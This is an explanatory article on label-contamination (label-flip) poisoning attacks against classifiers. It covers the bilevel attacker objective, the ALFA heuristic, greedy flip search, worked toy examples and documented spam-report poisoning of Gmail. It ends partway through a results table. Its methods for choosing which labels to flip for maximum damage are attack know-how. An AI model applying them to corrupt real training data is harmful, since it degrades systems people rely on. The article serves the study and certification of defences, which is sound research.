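# Why label-contamination attacks are expected to maximise test loss while keeping training loss low

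## Training on labelled data and how labels get corrupted

In a label-contamination attack, someone changes some of the labels in a machine-learning system's training data and leaves everything else unchanged. For instance, a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and an attacker swaps some of those marks without changing the emails. The name comes from Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*; other researchers call the same thing a "label-flip attack" or "label poisoning". Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, classify it as data poisoning, which corrupts training, and distinguish it from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model.

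In the usual account, the attacker wants a system that fits the corrupted training data well but fails on new data with correct labels. This means the training loss stays low while the test loss goes as high as the attacker can push it. The high test loss is the damage the attacker is after. The reason the training loss should also be low is less obvious and depends on how training works.

### Examples, scores and loss

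A training example is a pair (x, y). The input x is a list of numbers describing the thing to classify, such as how often each of several thousand words occurs in an email, and the label y is the right answer. With two classes, we can write the labels as +1 (spam) and −1 (legitimate). A classifier f turns an input into a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the prediction. The inputs whose score is zero form the decision boundary. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

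The obvious measure of a classifier is its error rate, the share of examples it gets wrong. Training procedures rarely use the error rate directly, because a small adjustment to the classifier usually leaves it unchanged, which gives no indication of which adjustments would help. They use a loss function instead, which assigns a graded penalty to each prediction. The most important loss function in work on label attacks is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when the margin y f(x) is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1.

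| Margin y f(x) | Prediction | Errors counted | Hinge loss | Hinge loss if someone flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | right, but barely | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | wrong | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Over these three examples, the error rate is one third and the average hinge loss is about 0.83. The example with margin 0.5 is classified correctly but still adds to the loss. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin, so the examples a classifier gets right by the largest margin produce the largest loss when their labels are flipped.

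*Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2013) describes the hinge loss as a convex upper bound on the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Because the hinge loss is convex, an optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Because it is an upper bound, a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate, so if the average is 0.05, at most 5% of the examples can be wrong. But a low error rate does not guarantee a low hinge loss. One example with margin −10 adds 11 to the total loss and only one to the count of errors, so a large test loss can come from a few badly misclassified examples. The literature does not always keep the two quantities separate. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) describes the attacker as maximising classification error but formulates the attack as maximising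 loss.

### What the learner minimises

The learner, meaning whoever trains the classifier, looks for the f that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible: the loss on the training examples and a penalty on complexity. Early research on label attacks mostly targeted one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). For an SVM, in the notation of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, the sum is

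½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), where f(x) = w·x + b.

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, b shifts the boundary, and C is a setting that fixes how much the loss counts against the penalty. Taking the average loss instead of the sum only rescales C. (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write γ for this setting and use C for the attacker's budget, which is a trap for anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

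The penalty ½‖w‖² limits how fast the score can change between nearby inputs. Suppose two training examples lie a distance d apart and carry opposite labels. For both to have zero hinge loss, the score has to rise from −1 to +1 across that distance, which requires ‖w‖ to be at least 2/d and the penalty to be at least 2/d². This minimum penalty is 0.5 at d = 2 and 50 at d = 0.2. Now suppose one of the two labels is wrong, and correctly labelled neighbours hold the score around that example at +1. Leaving the wrong label unfitted gives a hinge loss of 2, which is multiplied by C in the training objective. With C = 1 this adds only 2 to the objective, far less than the penalty of 50 needed to fit the label at d = 0.2, so training leaves it unfitted. With C = 100 it adds 200, and fitting the wrong label gives a lower objective. How closely a classifier follows bad labels therefore depends partly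 on the learner's choice of C.

The penalty has a second use on clean data. If the SVM can give every training example a margin of at least 1, all the losses are zero and only the penalty remains to be minimised. Every example then lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest w puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the classes. The true boundary must lie in that gap, and the middle is the sensible guess. *Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* notes that classifiers with such wide gaps tend to perform well on new data.

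A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel SVM scores a new input by adding up the labels of the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight and by the example's similarity to the new input. With a linear kernel, the boundary between classes is a straight line, or a flat surface when the inputs have more than two numbers, and many problems have no good boundary of that shape. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes similarity fall off with distance, so nearby examples affect the score most and the boundary can bend around clusters or form closed regions. An example with a flipped label pushes the score towards the wrong class, though training caps each example's learned weight at C.

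Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that SVMs with an RBF kernel are easier to damage with label-flipping attacks than linear ones. They attribute this to examples lying more sparsely in the RBF kernel's feature space, so that flipping a single label moves the decision boundary further.

### Training loss and test loss

The training loss is a classifier's average loss on the examples used to train it. The test loss is its average loss on new, correctly labelled examples. Only the test loss matters to users, because they need the classifier for new data, such as incoming emails that nobody has sorted yet.

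The learner cannot minimise the test loss directly because the mail it will be tested on has not arrived yet, so it minimises the training loss instead. This relies on the assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same source. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an old proof by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that uses this assumption to analyse the perceptron, a linear classifier from 1957. The perceptron runs through the training examples and adjusts its weights after each mistake. If a boundary separates the two classes with a margin, the number of adjustments is bounded, however many passes the perceptron makes over the data.

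Training on n of n + 1 examples and testing on the one left out is equivalent to testing on a fresh example, because all the examples come from the same source. Leaving an example out can change the result only if the perceptron would have made an adjustment on it, and the ceiling limits the number of such examples. The chance of a mistake on fresh data is therefore at most the ceiling (averaged over possible training sets) divided by n + 1, and it shrinks as the data grow.

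A label attack means that training examples are no longer interchangeable with test examples, because the attacker supplies some of the training labels while all the test labels still come from the original source. A low training loss is then evidence that the model fits the corrupted labels well. How much it implies about the model's fit to the correct labels depends on how many labels the attacker changed, and which ones.

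### How an outsider gets hold of the labels

An attacker who can alter only the labels is plausible, because inputs and labels often reach the learner separately. Emails and camera images can be collected automatically, but a person has to judge what label each one gets, and that person is often someone the model's developers don't know.

Paid crowds are one such source. Zhao, An and colleagues give the example of Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies pay online workers for small tasks such as labelling. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, add a shared teacher model, whose outputs are used as labels to train another model. In both cases a third party controls the labels but not the data, so a defender who inspects the images will find them unchanged. Labels can also be corrupted after the annotators have finished. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching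 the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, give the examples of tampered annotation software and an employee at a data supplier who can edit the label fields but not the raw data.

Attackers can also corrupt labels through user feedback. Many spam filters retrain on their users' reports, and an attacker needs only an account that the same filter protects, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompted people submitting files to confirm its verdicts and could then learn from their replies, so a dishonest confirmation could add a flipped label to its training data.

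Attackers have tried the spam route in practice. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers differ from the textbook attacker because they wanted to move the boundary in their favour rather than maximise error, which is a narrower aim, and because they can write emails as well as label them. The other routes are mostly inferred from how companies organise their labelling.

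Some systems let outsiders submit data but not choose its labels. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a malware database, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus signatures or some other outside process decide the label.

### Flip rate and budget

The flip rate η is the share of training labels that the attacker changes. The budget limits those changes, usually as a count of flips. With 200 training examples and a budget of 20 flips, η can reach 10%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert allow a more general version in which some flips use more of the budget than others. That makes sense if some false labels are riskier to plant, although in their experiments every flip uses 1 unit of the budget.

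The number of flipped labels doesn't show which labels the attacker can reach, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the flip rate into two factors, the fraction of the data that the attacker controls and the fraction of those labels that the attacker may flip. An attacker who controls half the data and may flip a tenth of its labels can flip 5% of all labels, and so can one who controls 5% of the data and may flip every label in it. In their experiments, broad access with a low flip limit could do more harm than narrow access with a high one, presumably because the attacker has more labels to choose from. Their attacker reads the model's parameters during training and chooses new flips in every round, so it has far more information than a crowd worker who labels a batch of images once.

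### Random errors and chosen errors

Some labels are wrong even without an attacker, because annotators get tired or misread instructions. Statisticians have long studied these errors as random label noise, in which chance decides which labels are wrong. In adversarial label noise, an attacker chooses incorrect labels for the harm they will cause. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes the two problems on this basis.

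Random and adversarial label flips can have very different effects at the same flip rate. If random errors flip 20 of 100 labels, any large group of similar inputs will still have about four correct labels for each wrong one, so a classifier that follows the local majority will mostly be right. An attacker can instead put all 20 flips in a region of 30 examples. Two thirds of the labels there are then wrong, and the same classifier gives the wrong answer throughout the region.

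*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is the early study of this problem for SVMs, which the researchers called a "preliminary investigation". They showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert SVM training, and proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples. Some later work attributes the first label attack to a 2012 paper by the same three researchers, but that attack inserts new malicious points into the training set.

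A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert chose which labels to flip by solving an optimisation problem, and compared the results with random flips. They trained SVMs on 100 artificial two-dimensional examples, flipped 20 labels and measured the error on 800 clean test examples. Random flips hardly changed the error rate. Chosen flips raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% for an RBF-kernel SVM on one pattern, and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. They also tried flipping the labels closest to the boundary, as a careless annotator might, and this did the least damage of the deliberate strategies. On many of ten real data sets, with 200 training examples each, 20 chosen flips raised an RBF-kernel SVM's error to 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing when the two classes are equally common.

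Those training sets are tiny. With the RBF kernel, the attacker had to flip a larger percentage of labels to reach 50% as the training set grew, so small sets make the attack look more effective. With the linear kernel, the percentage stayed roughly the same. However, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found the gap between chosen and random flips on larger data, the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same number of flips of each kind.

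## What the attacker maximises and what the learner minimises

An attacker who only changes labels cannot change the classifier directly, so choosing which labels to flip well requires predicting how the learner will respond. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraints include a second optimisation problem, in this case the learner's training.

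### The two levels

Call the original training set S and the poisoned one S′. Both contain the same n inputs. For each example the attacker sets a switch zᵢ to 1 to flip the label or to 0 to leave it alone. The label in S′ is then yᵢ′ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), which equals yᵢ when the switch is 0 and −yᵢ when it is 1. The attacker's problem is:

maximise over z: Σ V(y, f′(x)), summed over the examples (x, y) of a test set T

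subject to: f′ minimises C · Σ V(yᵢ′, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖², summed over the n examples of S′

and: Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B, where every zᵢ is 0 or 1.

V is the loss function, which for an SVM is the hinge loss. C is still the weight the learner gives the loss, and B is the attacker's budget.

The top line is the total loss of the poisoned classifier f′ on correctly labelled test examples, which the attacker maximises. The middle line is ordinary training, with the same SVM objective as before up to a constant factor, but with yᵢ′ in place of yᵢ. The attacker has to accept the classifier that this training produces. The bottom line is the budget, where cᵢ is the cost of flipping label i.

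Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute part of the problem's difficulty to a conflict between the top two lines. The learner wants a classifier with a small loss that generalises well, while the attacker wants the same classifier to have a large loss and generalise badly. The conflict is only partial because the two lines measure loss on different data. If the attacker flips nothing, S′ is the same as S, and training that lowers the loss on S will usually lower the test loss too. Once some labels are wrong, fitting them helps the attacker, while fitting the remaining labels still works against the attack.

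Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), had set up a similar problem for an attacker who adds a new training example. The attacker copies an existing example, flips the copy's label, and then moves its input step by step in whichever direction most increases the SVM's loss on held-out data, updating the SVM after each step. Mei and Zhu, in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), generalised the problem to any learner whose training is itself an optimisation problem. They call the choice of data the upper level and the training the lower level. Their attacker can have aims other than a high test loss, such as pushing the classifier towards a particular set of weights, and they left attacks on class labels to future work.

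### Ten inputs and two flips

A small example can be solved by hand. The training inputs are the numbers 1 to 10, and the correct label is −1 for 1 to 5 and +1 for 6 to 10. The learner predicts −1 for every input up to a cut and +1 for every input after it, and it chooses the cut with the fewest training errors. On S, it chooses the cut after 5, which makes no errors. The attacker can flip two labels. The last column of the table shows how the resulting classifier performs on the same ten inputs with their correct labels.

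| Labels flipped | Labels of 1 to 10 in S′ | Errors on S′ if the cut stays after 5 | Cut the learner picks | Errors on S′ | Errors on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − − − − − + + + + + | 0 | after 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | − − − − − − − + + + | 2 | after 7 | 0 | 2 (at 6, 7) |
| 7 and 8 | − − − − − + − − + + | 2 | after 8 | 1 (at 6) | 3 (at 6, 7, 8) |
| 9 and 10 | − − − − − + + + − − | 2 | after 5 | 2 (at 9, 10) | 0 |

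If the attacker flips the labels of 6 and 7, the cut after 7 fits all ten training labels, so the training error is 0% and the data looks clean. The cut gets 6 and 7 wrong by the correct labels, so its clean error is 20%.

Flipping the labels at 7 and 8 leaves the correct +1 at 6 between the −1 class and the two wrong labels. The cut after 5 now makes two training errors, the cut after 6 three, the cut after 7 two and the cut after 8 one, so the learner cuts after 8. The training error is 10%, from the example at 6, and the clean error is 30%. The attacker flipped two labels but caused three clean errors, because the learner misclassifies 6 in order to fit the wrong labels at 7 and 8.

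Flipping the labels of 9 and 10 doesn't help the attacker, because the learner still cuts after 5. That cut makes two training errors. To fit both wrong labels, the learner would have to cut after 10 and predict −1 for everything, which makes three errors, on 6, 7 and 8. The training error is therefore 20% and the clean error is 0%.

The cuts after 5 and after 8 disagree only about 6, 7 and 8. Every other example counts the same under both, so the learner moves if the attacker controls most of the labels in between. Two flips are a majority of three labels but only half of four, and 30% is therefore the most damage that two flips can guarantee here. (The same counting gives a general limit on the damage.)

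If the attacker flips 8 and 9, the cuts after 5 and after 9 tie on S′ with two errors each, all among the four labels between them. The clean error is 0% if the learner picks the cut after 5 and 40% if it picks the cut after 9. A bilevel problem needs a rule for such ties. The "optimistic" rule, as in the title of *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), settles them in favour of the upper level, so an attacker who uses it would assume a clean error of 40%.

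### Where the low training loss comes from

The training loss enters the attacker's problem only through the constraint that the learner minimises it, whatever the labels are. Mei and Zhu make the same assumption in a footnote.

Suppose the learner minimises errors, as in the example, and the original classifier makes no mistakes on S. On S′ that classifier gets exactly the flipped labels wrong, so its training error equals the flip rate η. The learner can still choose it, and will choose a different one only if that does at least as well on S′. The training error therefore cannot exceed η, even if the attacker picks labels at random. In the example, η was 20% and the three attacks gave training errors of 0%, 10% and 20%.

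Those figures are a poor guide to the damage, since the attack with the perfect fit did less harm than the one that left an error. An attacker needs some wrong classifier to fit S′ better than the right one does, which can happen even when the wrong classifier fits S′ imperfectly.

The fit can even be quite bad if the learner minimises a loss instead of counting errors. For example, with the same flips at 9 and 10, the learner could train a linear SVM with the score f(x) = wx + b. If C is large, the SVM trained on S has the score 2x − 11, which puts the boundary at 5.5 and has zero hinge loss. On S′, that classifier has a hinge loss of 8 at input 9 and 10 at input 10, because the loss on a misclassified input grows with its distance from the boundary. A constant score of −1 has a hinge loss of 2 at each of 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 6 instead of 18. It also has no complexity penalty, because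 w = 0. No other straight line has a total loss as low as 6, so the learner picks the constant score for any value of C.

The poisoned SVM predicts −1 for everything. Its clean error is 50%, its training error is 30%, and its average training loss has risen from 0 to 0.6. The flips do serious damage here, although they were useless against the error-counting learner, and they make the SVM fit its training data noticeably worse than before.

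A few attackers want the model to fit its training data poorly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lists a denial-of-service attack that aims to stop the model from converging on its training set. This goal is different from a high test loss, although Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use the same term for the ordinary attack on test error.

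### Flips that only work together

The attacker would have to evaluate combinations of label flips, because a single flip can change the classifier and, with it, the damage every other flip would do. For this reason, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert reject scoring each label by how much damage its flip does and then flipping the labels with the highest scores.

In the ten-input example, a step-by-step search misses the most damaging pair of flips. Suppose the learner settles ties by choosing the cut nearest to 5. Flipping 7 alone produces a tie between the cuts after 5 and after 7, so the learner keeps the cut after 5. Flipping 8 alone leaves the cut after 5 as the single best fit. Flipping both raises the clean error to 30%, more than any other pair except their mirror image, 3 and 4. An attacker who takes the best single flip first would choose 6 (or 5, which is just as good), for a clean error of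 10%. The best second flip after 6 is 7, which raises the clean error to only 20%, and the search stops there.

The attacker in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses this kind of search. It retrains the classifier once for each label it has not yet flipped, with that label flipped, then keeps the flip that most increases the loss on held-out data and repeats. With 100 training examples and 20 flips, this requires training the classifier 1,810 times, whereas testing every possible set of 20 labels would require training it about 5 × 10²⁰ times.

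Even with the shortcut, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's average test error by 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 4.5 on a spam data set and 6.0 on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The increase from the most harmful choice of 20 flips is unknown.

Flips stop interacting in one special case, which also makes clear where the interaction comes from. Without the term b, a kernel SVM's score at a test input t is Σ yᵢ′ αᵢ Q(t, i), where the αᵢ are the learned weights (at most C) and Q gives the similarities. Flipping one label normally changes the weights of other examples too. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, prove that if C is small enough, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. (For each training example, the absolute similarities to all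 the training examples must add up to at most 1/C.)

In that case, flipping label i changes the score at t by ±2C · Q(t, i), regardless of the other flips. To change the prediction at t with as few flips as possible, the attacker flips the labels that contribute most to it. This is fast enough to run on CIFAR-10, where Mohgaonkar and colleagues could guarantee that some predictions would not change under any 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. But the rule is optimal for only one test input at a time. The attacker in the bilevel problem has to choose a single set of flips for the whole test set, and the flips that do most damage at one input may do little at another.

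### Why the best flips are out of reach

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best label flips by brute force. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and each requires training a new SVM. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Even at a billion SVMs per second, the search would have taken over 200 trillion years.

A cleverer method might avoid most of those combinations, but it is doubtful that one exists for every case. Even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the SVM version as an NP-hard subset-selection problem with SVM training nested inside it. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and small problems can still be solvable.

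Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solve some of these problems exactly in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Because SVM training is convex, they can replace the middle line of the bilevel problem with equations and inequalities that hold only at the learner's optimum. Further rewriting turns both levels into one mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has three yes-or-no variables for every labelled example, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred training examples.

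Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Their results hold for infinitely wide networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular kernel. One of their data sets had 20 labelled nodes. By flipping four of these labels, an attacker could change any one test prediction, if the flips were chosen for that prediction alone. But for each of the graph networks they compared, any single choice of four flips would leave over 40% of the predictions unchanged. For two of the networks, a fifth flip reduced that share by only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers call this plateau surprising and have no explanation for it.

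Sosnin and colleagues go further by putting every step of the training run into a single optimisation program. This matters for neural networks because they are trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps, which may not reach the exact minimum that the bilevel problem assumes. Their method finds attacks that are provably the worst possible for a given starting point and order of the data, but so far only for small, linear models.

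The problem is hard partly because a class label can only be flipped or left alone. Mei and Zhu give an example with ordinary numbers instead of classes, the yearly count of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by 0.1 days a year, and a hypothetical attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the counts. Least squares has an explicit formula for the fitted line, which replaces the lower-level problem, so the attack that takes the least effort has a formula too. If effort is measured by the total size of the changes, the best attack alters a single year. There is no such formula for flipping the labels of an SVM, so Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used an approximation called ALFA, which merges the two levels into one minimisation.

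The problem is even harder if the attacker can choose new flips in every round of training, because the value of a flip then depends on all later rounds. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study this case and replace the long-term goal with a short-term one, in which the attacker picks the labels that push the next training step furthest in the wrong direction.

### What stands in for the test set

Another difficulty with the top line of the bilevel problem is that the attacker doesn't have the test set. The usual substitute is a validation set of correctly labelled examples that the learner does not train on. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assume that the attacker can draw these examples from the same source as the training data. In their experiment on artificial data, the SVM trains on 25 examples per class and the attacker measures the damage on 500 per class.

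*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the training set either can collect similar data and split it in two. The attacker then trains a stand-in for the learner's model on one part plus the poison, and measures how badly it performs on the other.

An attack tuned to a validation set might work only on that set, so researchers also test it on other data. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, an attacker changes the numerical labels in a training set of 100 examples to maximise the loss on a known validation set. The poisoned model also does badly on a test set that the attacker did not use.

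The other substitute is S itself with its original labels, as in the ten-input example, which requires no extra data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues use it because the attacker, like the learner, doesn't know the test distribution. Their attacker's objective also includes the learner's complexity penalty, so a set of flips can score well by making the SVM's weights larger, even if its predictions hardly change.

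Scoring on S has a more serious weakness, because the classifier trained on the same inputs. This does little harm if the classifier is rigid. When the cut moves from 5 to 8, a new input of 6.5 gets the wrong label along with 6 and 7, so errors on S come with errors on new inputs. But a flexible classifier may be able to fit each wrong label separately and still classify nearby inputs correctly. Its clean error on S would then equal the flip rate, and the attacker would count every flip as a success even though new inputs still got the right label.

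## Choosing labels that the original classifier rejects and the new one accepts

In the bilevel problem, the attacker's objective is only a high test loss, and any low training loss comes from the learner minimising it. When exhaustive search failed, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert turned to an approximation called ALFA (Adversarial Label Flips Attack), in which the attacker's objective includes a good fit to the poisoned training set but leaves out the test loss. The usual account of label-contamination attacks follows ALFA's reasoning closely, so it matters whether a good fit to the poisoned labels implies a bad fit to the correct ones.

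### The ALFA objective

ALFA makes two substitutions. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first let the attacker maximise the loss on S, with its original labels, instead of the loss on a test set. They then replace the loss on S with a comparison between two classifiers on S′. The comparison uses a function g, which takes any set D of labelled examples and any classifier f:

g(D, f) = C · Σ V(y, f(x)) + ‖f‖², summed over the examples (x, y) of D.

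This is the quantity the learner minimises in training, except that D can differ from the set on which the learner trained f. If f₀ is the original classifier and f′ the poisoned one, the attacker's problem is:

minimise over z: g(S′, f′) − g(S′, f₀)

subject to the same budget as before.

The first term is low when the poisoned classifier fits the poisoned labels well, and the second is high when the original classifier fits them badly, so the attacker looks for labels that meet both conditions. In the ten-input example with C = 10, flipping the labels of 9 and 10 gives the original linear SVM a score of 10 · 18 + 4 = 184 on S′ and the poisoned one a score of 10 · 6 = 60. The difference is 60 − 184 = −124.

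If the attacker flips nothing, S′ equals S, the learner gets f₀ again and the difference is zero. It can never be positive. Training picks the classifier with the smallest g on S′, and f₀ is one of the classifiers it could have picked, so g(S′, f′) ≤ g(S′, f₀) whatever the labels are. Call the size of the difference the gain:

gain = g(S′, f₀) − g(S′, f′).

ALFA looks for the label flips that maximise the original classifier's loss on the poisoned data minus the new classifier's loss on the same data.

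Xiao, Xiao and Eckert expect this strategy to produce a classifier whose loss is "low on S′ but high on S", and therefore high on the test set. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021) use the same idea in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, choosing poisoned examples that have the highest loss under the original classifier and the lowest under the poisoned one. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues add that the learning algorithm should still generalise well on the poisoned data "without noticing it".

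This objective is also easier to optimise. The learner minimises g(S′, f) over f, and the attacker minimises the same quantity minus g(S′, f₀). Because g(S′, f₀) doesn't depend on f, the two no longer conflict over the choice of f, as they did in the bilevel problem, and a single minimisation over labels and classifier together can replace the two levels. The attacker's objective seems to include low training loss at least partly because this makes the problem tractable.

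### How ALFA picks the labels

ALFA lists every training example twice, once with its correct label and once with the opposite one, and S′ must take exactly one copy from each pair. Each copy in S′ contributes its loss under the new classifier minus its loss under f₀. The objective adds up these differences, multiplies the sum by C and adds the new classifier's complexity penalty. (The penalty on f₀ is a constant, so ALFA drops it.)

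Choosing between whole copies is an integer programming problem, which is NP-hard in general. ALFA therefore allows fractions, such as 0.3 of the flipped copy and 0.7 of the correct one, and alternates between two easier steps. One step fixes the classifier and solves a linear program to find the best fractions within the budget. The other fixes the fractions and solves a convex quadratic program to refit the SVM, weighting each copy's loss by its fraction. Neither step can make the objective worse, and they usually converge after 5 to 10 rounds. ALFA then flips the labels whose flipped copies have the largest fractions.

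The alternation took about three seconds on 300 training examples, whereas the brute-force search had run for a month without finishing. However, the alternation can stop at a set of label flips that no single step improves, even if a very different set would score better.

Vasu and colleagues show that the fractions are unnecessary when every flip uses the same amount of the attacker's budget. The objective is then a sum with one term per example, so the best choice is to sort the examples by how much flipping each one improves the objective and flip those at the top of the list.

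For an SVM, the sorting rule is easy to write down. Let J(m) be the change in hinge loss when someone flips the label of an example with margin m:

J(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m).

The function J always rises with the margin. For example, J(−1) is −2, J(0.5) is 1 and J(2) is 3. Each example's score is J(m) − J(m′), where m is its margin under the original classifier and m′ is its margin under the refitted one, both measured against its correct label. ALFA flips the labels of the examples with the highest scores, which are those where refitting has moved the classifier furthest from the correct answer.

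ALFA has no refitted classifier in the first round, so it sets all the new losses to zero, as if the learner could fit any label perfectly. The score is then J(m), which is highest for correctly classified examples far from the boundary. This makes the first round nearly the same as farthest-first, a simple strategy that flips the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert use farthest-first as a baseline to represent a malicious annotator who mislabels the easiest cases.

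Refitting lets the attacker correct the first choice of flips by showing which flipped labels the learner would not fit. Suppose example A starts with a margin of 3 and example B with a margin of 1.2, and the attacker can flip only one.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin under the original classifier | 3 | 1.2 |
| Score in the first round | 4 | 2.2 |
| Margin after refitting | 2.5 | −0.8 |
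| Score in the second round | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 2.2 + 1.6 = 3.8 |

ALFA first flips the label of point A. Suppose this flip hardly changes the refitted SVM, but the other flips in the same round move the boundary past point B, whose label is still correct. In the second round, ALFA restores A's correct label and flips B's, which reinforces the boundary's movement. Over several rounds, the flips tend to gather where the boundary is already moving. In one of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's artificial examples, the flips turned a linear boundary by almost 90 degrees.

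### From a good fit on S′ to failure on S

Both terms of the objective use the labels of S′, so neither measures loss on S or on test data. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert rely on the heuristic that a classifier that fits S′ will fail on S, which they support with an intuition about shifting the classifier rather than a proof.

In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) write the usual account as a formula in which the attacker minimises the poisoned classifier's loss on S′ minus its loss on a clean test set. Since the attacker has no test set, they replace the test loss with the original classifier's loss on S′, assuming that training and test data share a distribution.

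That assumption would justify replacing the test set with S if the classifier had not trained on S. It doesn't justify replacing the poisoned classifier with the original one, or replacing correct labels with poisoned ones. The original classifier's loss on S′ becomes large once the attacker flips a few labels it predicted with high confidence, even if those flips have no effect on the poisoned classifier.

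Xiao, Biggio and colleagues take a similar shortcut. Their stated objective is g(S, f′), the poisoned classifier's score on the original labels. They then present ALFA as an alternative way to pose the same problem, but the two objectives can favour different flips. To compare them, define

harm = g(S, f′) − g(S, f₀).

The second term is fixed, so maximising the harm is the same as maximising their stated objective. The harm can't be negative either, since f₀ is optimal on S. If we add the gain and the harm, the complexity penalties cancel, and so do the losses of all examples whose labels the attacker left alone:

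gain + harm = C · Σ [J(m) − J(m′)], summed over the flipped examples.

The right-hand side measures how far the classifier has moved at the flipped inputs. Between two sets of flips that move the classifier equally far by this measure, ALFA selects the one with the larger gain, which does less harm.

This happens in the ten-input example if we count errors instead of loss. Flipping 6 and 7 has a gain of 2 and causes two clean errors, while flipping 7 and 8 has a gain of 1 and causes three. An attacker using ALFA's objective would flip 6 and 7.

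The heuristic's main advantage over farthest-first is that it rules out flips that the learner would not fit. Such flips leave the classifier where it was, so the gain and the harm are both close to zero, and a search for a large gain avoids them. The heuristic is less useful for choosing among flips that the learner would fit.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) independently supports the idea that the model has to fit the poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied an attacker who adds new examples, choosing their inputs as well as their labels, to make the training loss as high as possible. They point out that this attacker may create examples that no model can fit alongside the clean data. Training then produces a model that fits the clean data but not the poison, so the test loss stays low.

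Their remedy supplies the connection that ALFA lacks between fitting the poisoned examples and failing on test data. The attacker first finds "decoy" parameters, which are known to have a high test loss, and then adds only examples that the decoy fits well. Fitting these examples pulls the model towards the decoy. On the Enron emails, with 3% poisoned data and a defence that removes high-loss examples, the test error was 23.7% with decoys and 10.0% without. Some of that difference arises because examples that the decoy fits well are also harder for the defence to filter out.

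If the classifier is flexible, an attack that does a lot of harm on S may not do the same on new inputs. Loss can also rise without the classifier making any new errors, which is why *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* criticises attack objectives that maximise the hinge loss.

### What Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's experiments on artificial data used two patterns, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. The test errors after 20 flips among 100 training labels, in per cent, were:

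| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest to the boundary | Farthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
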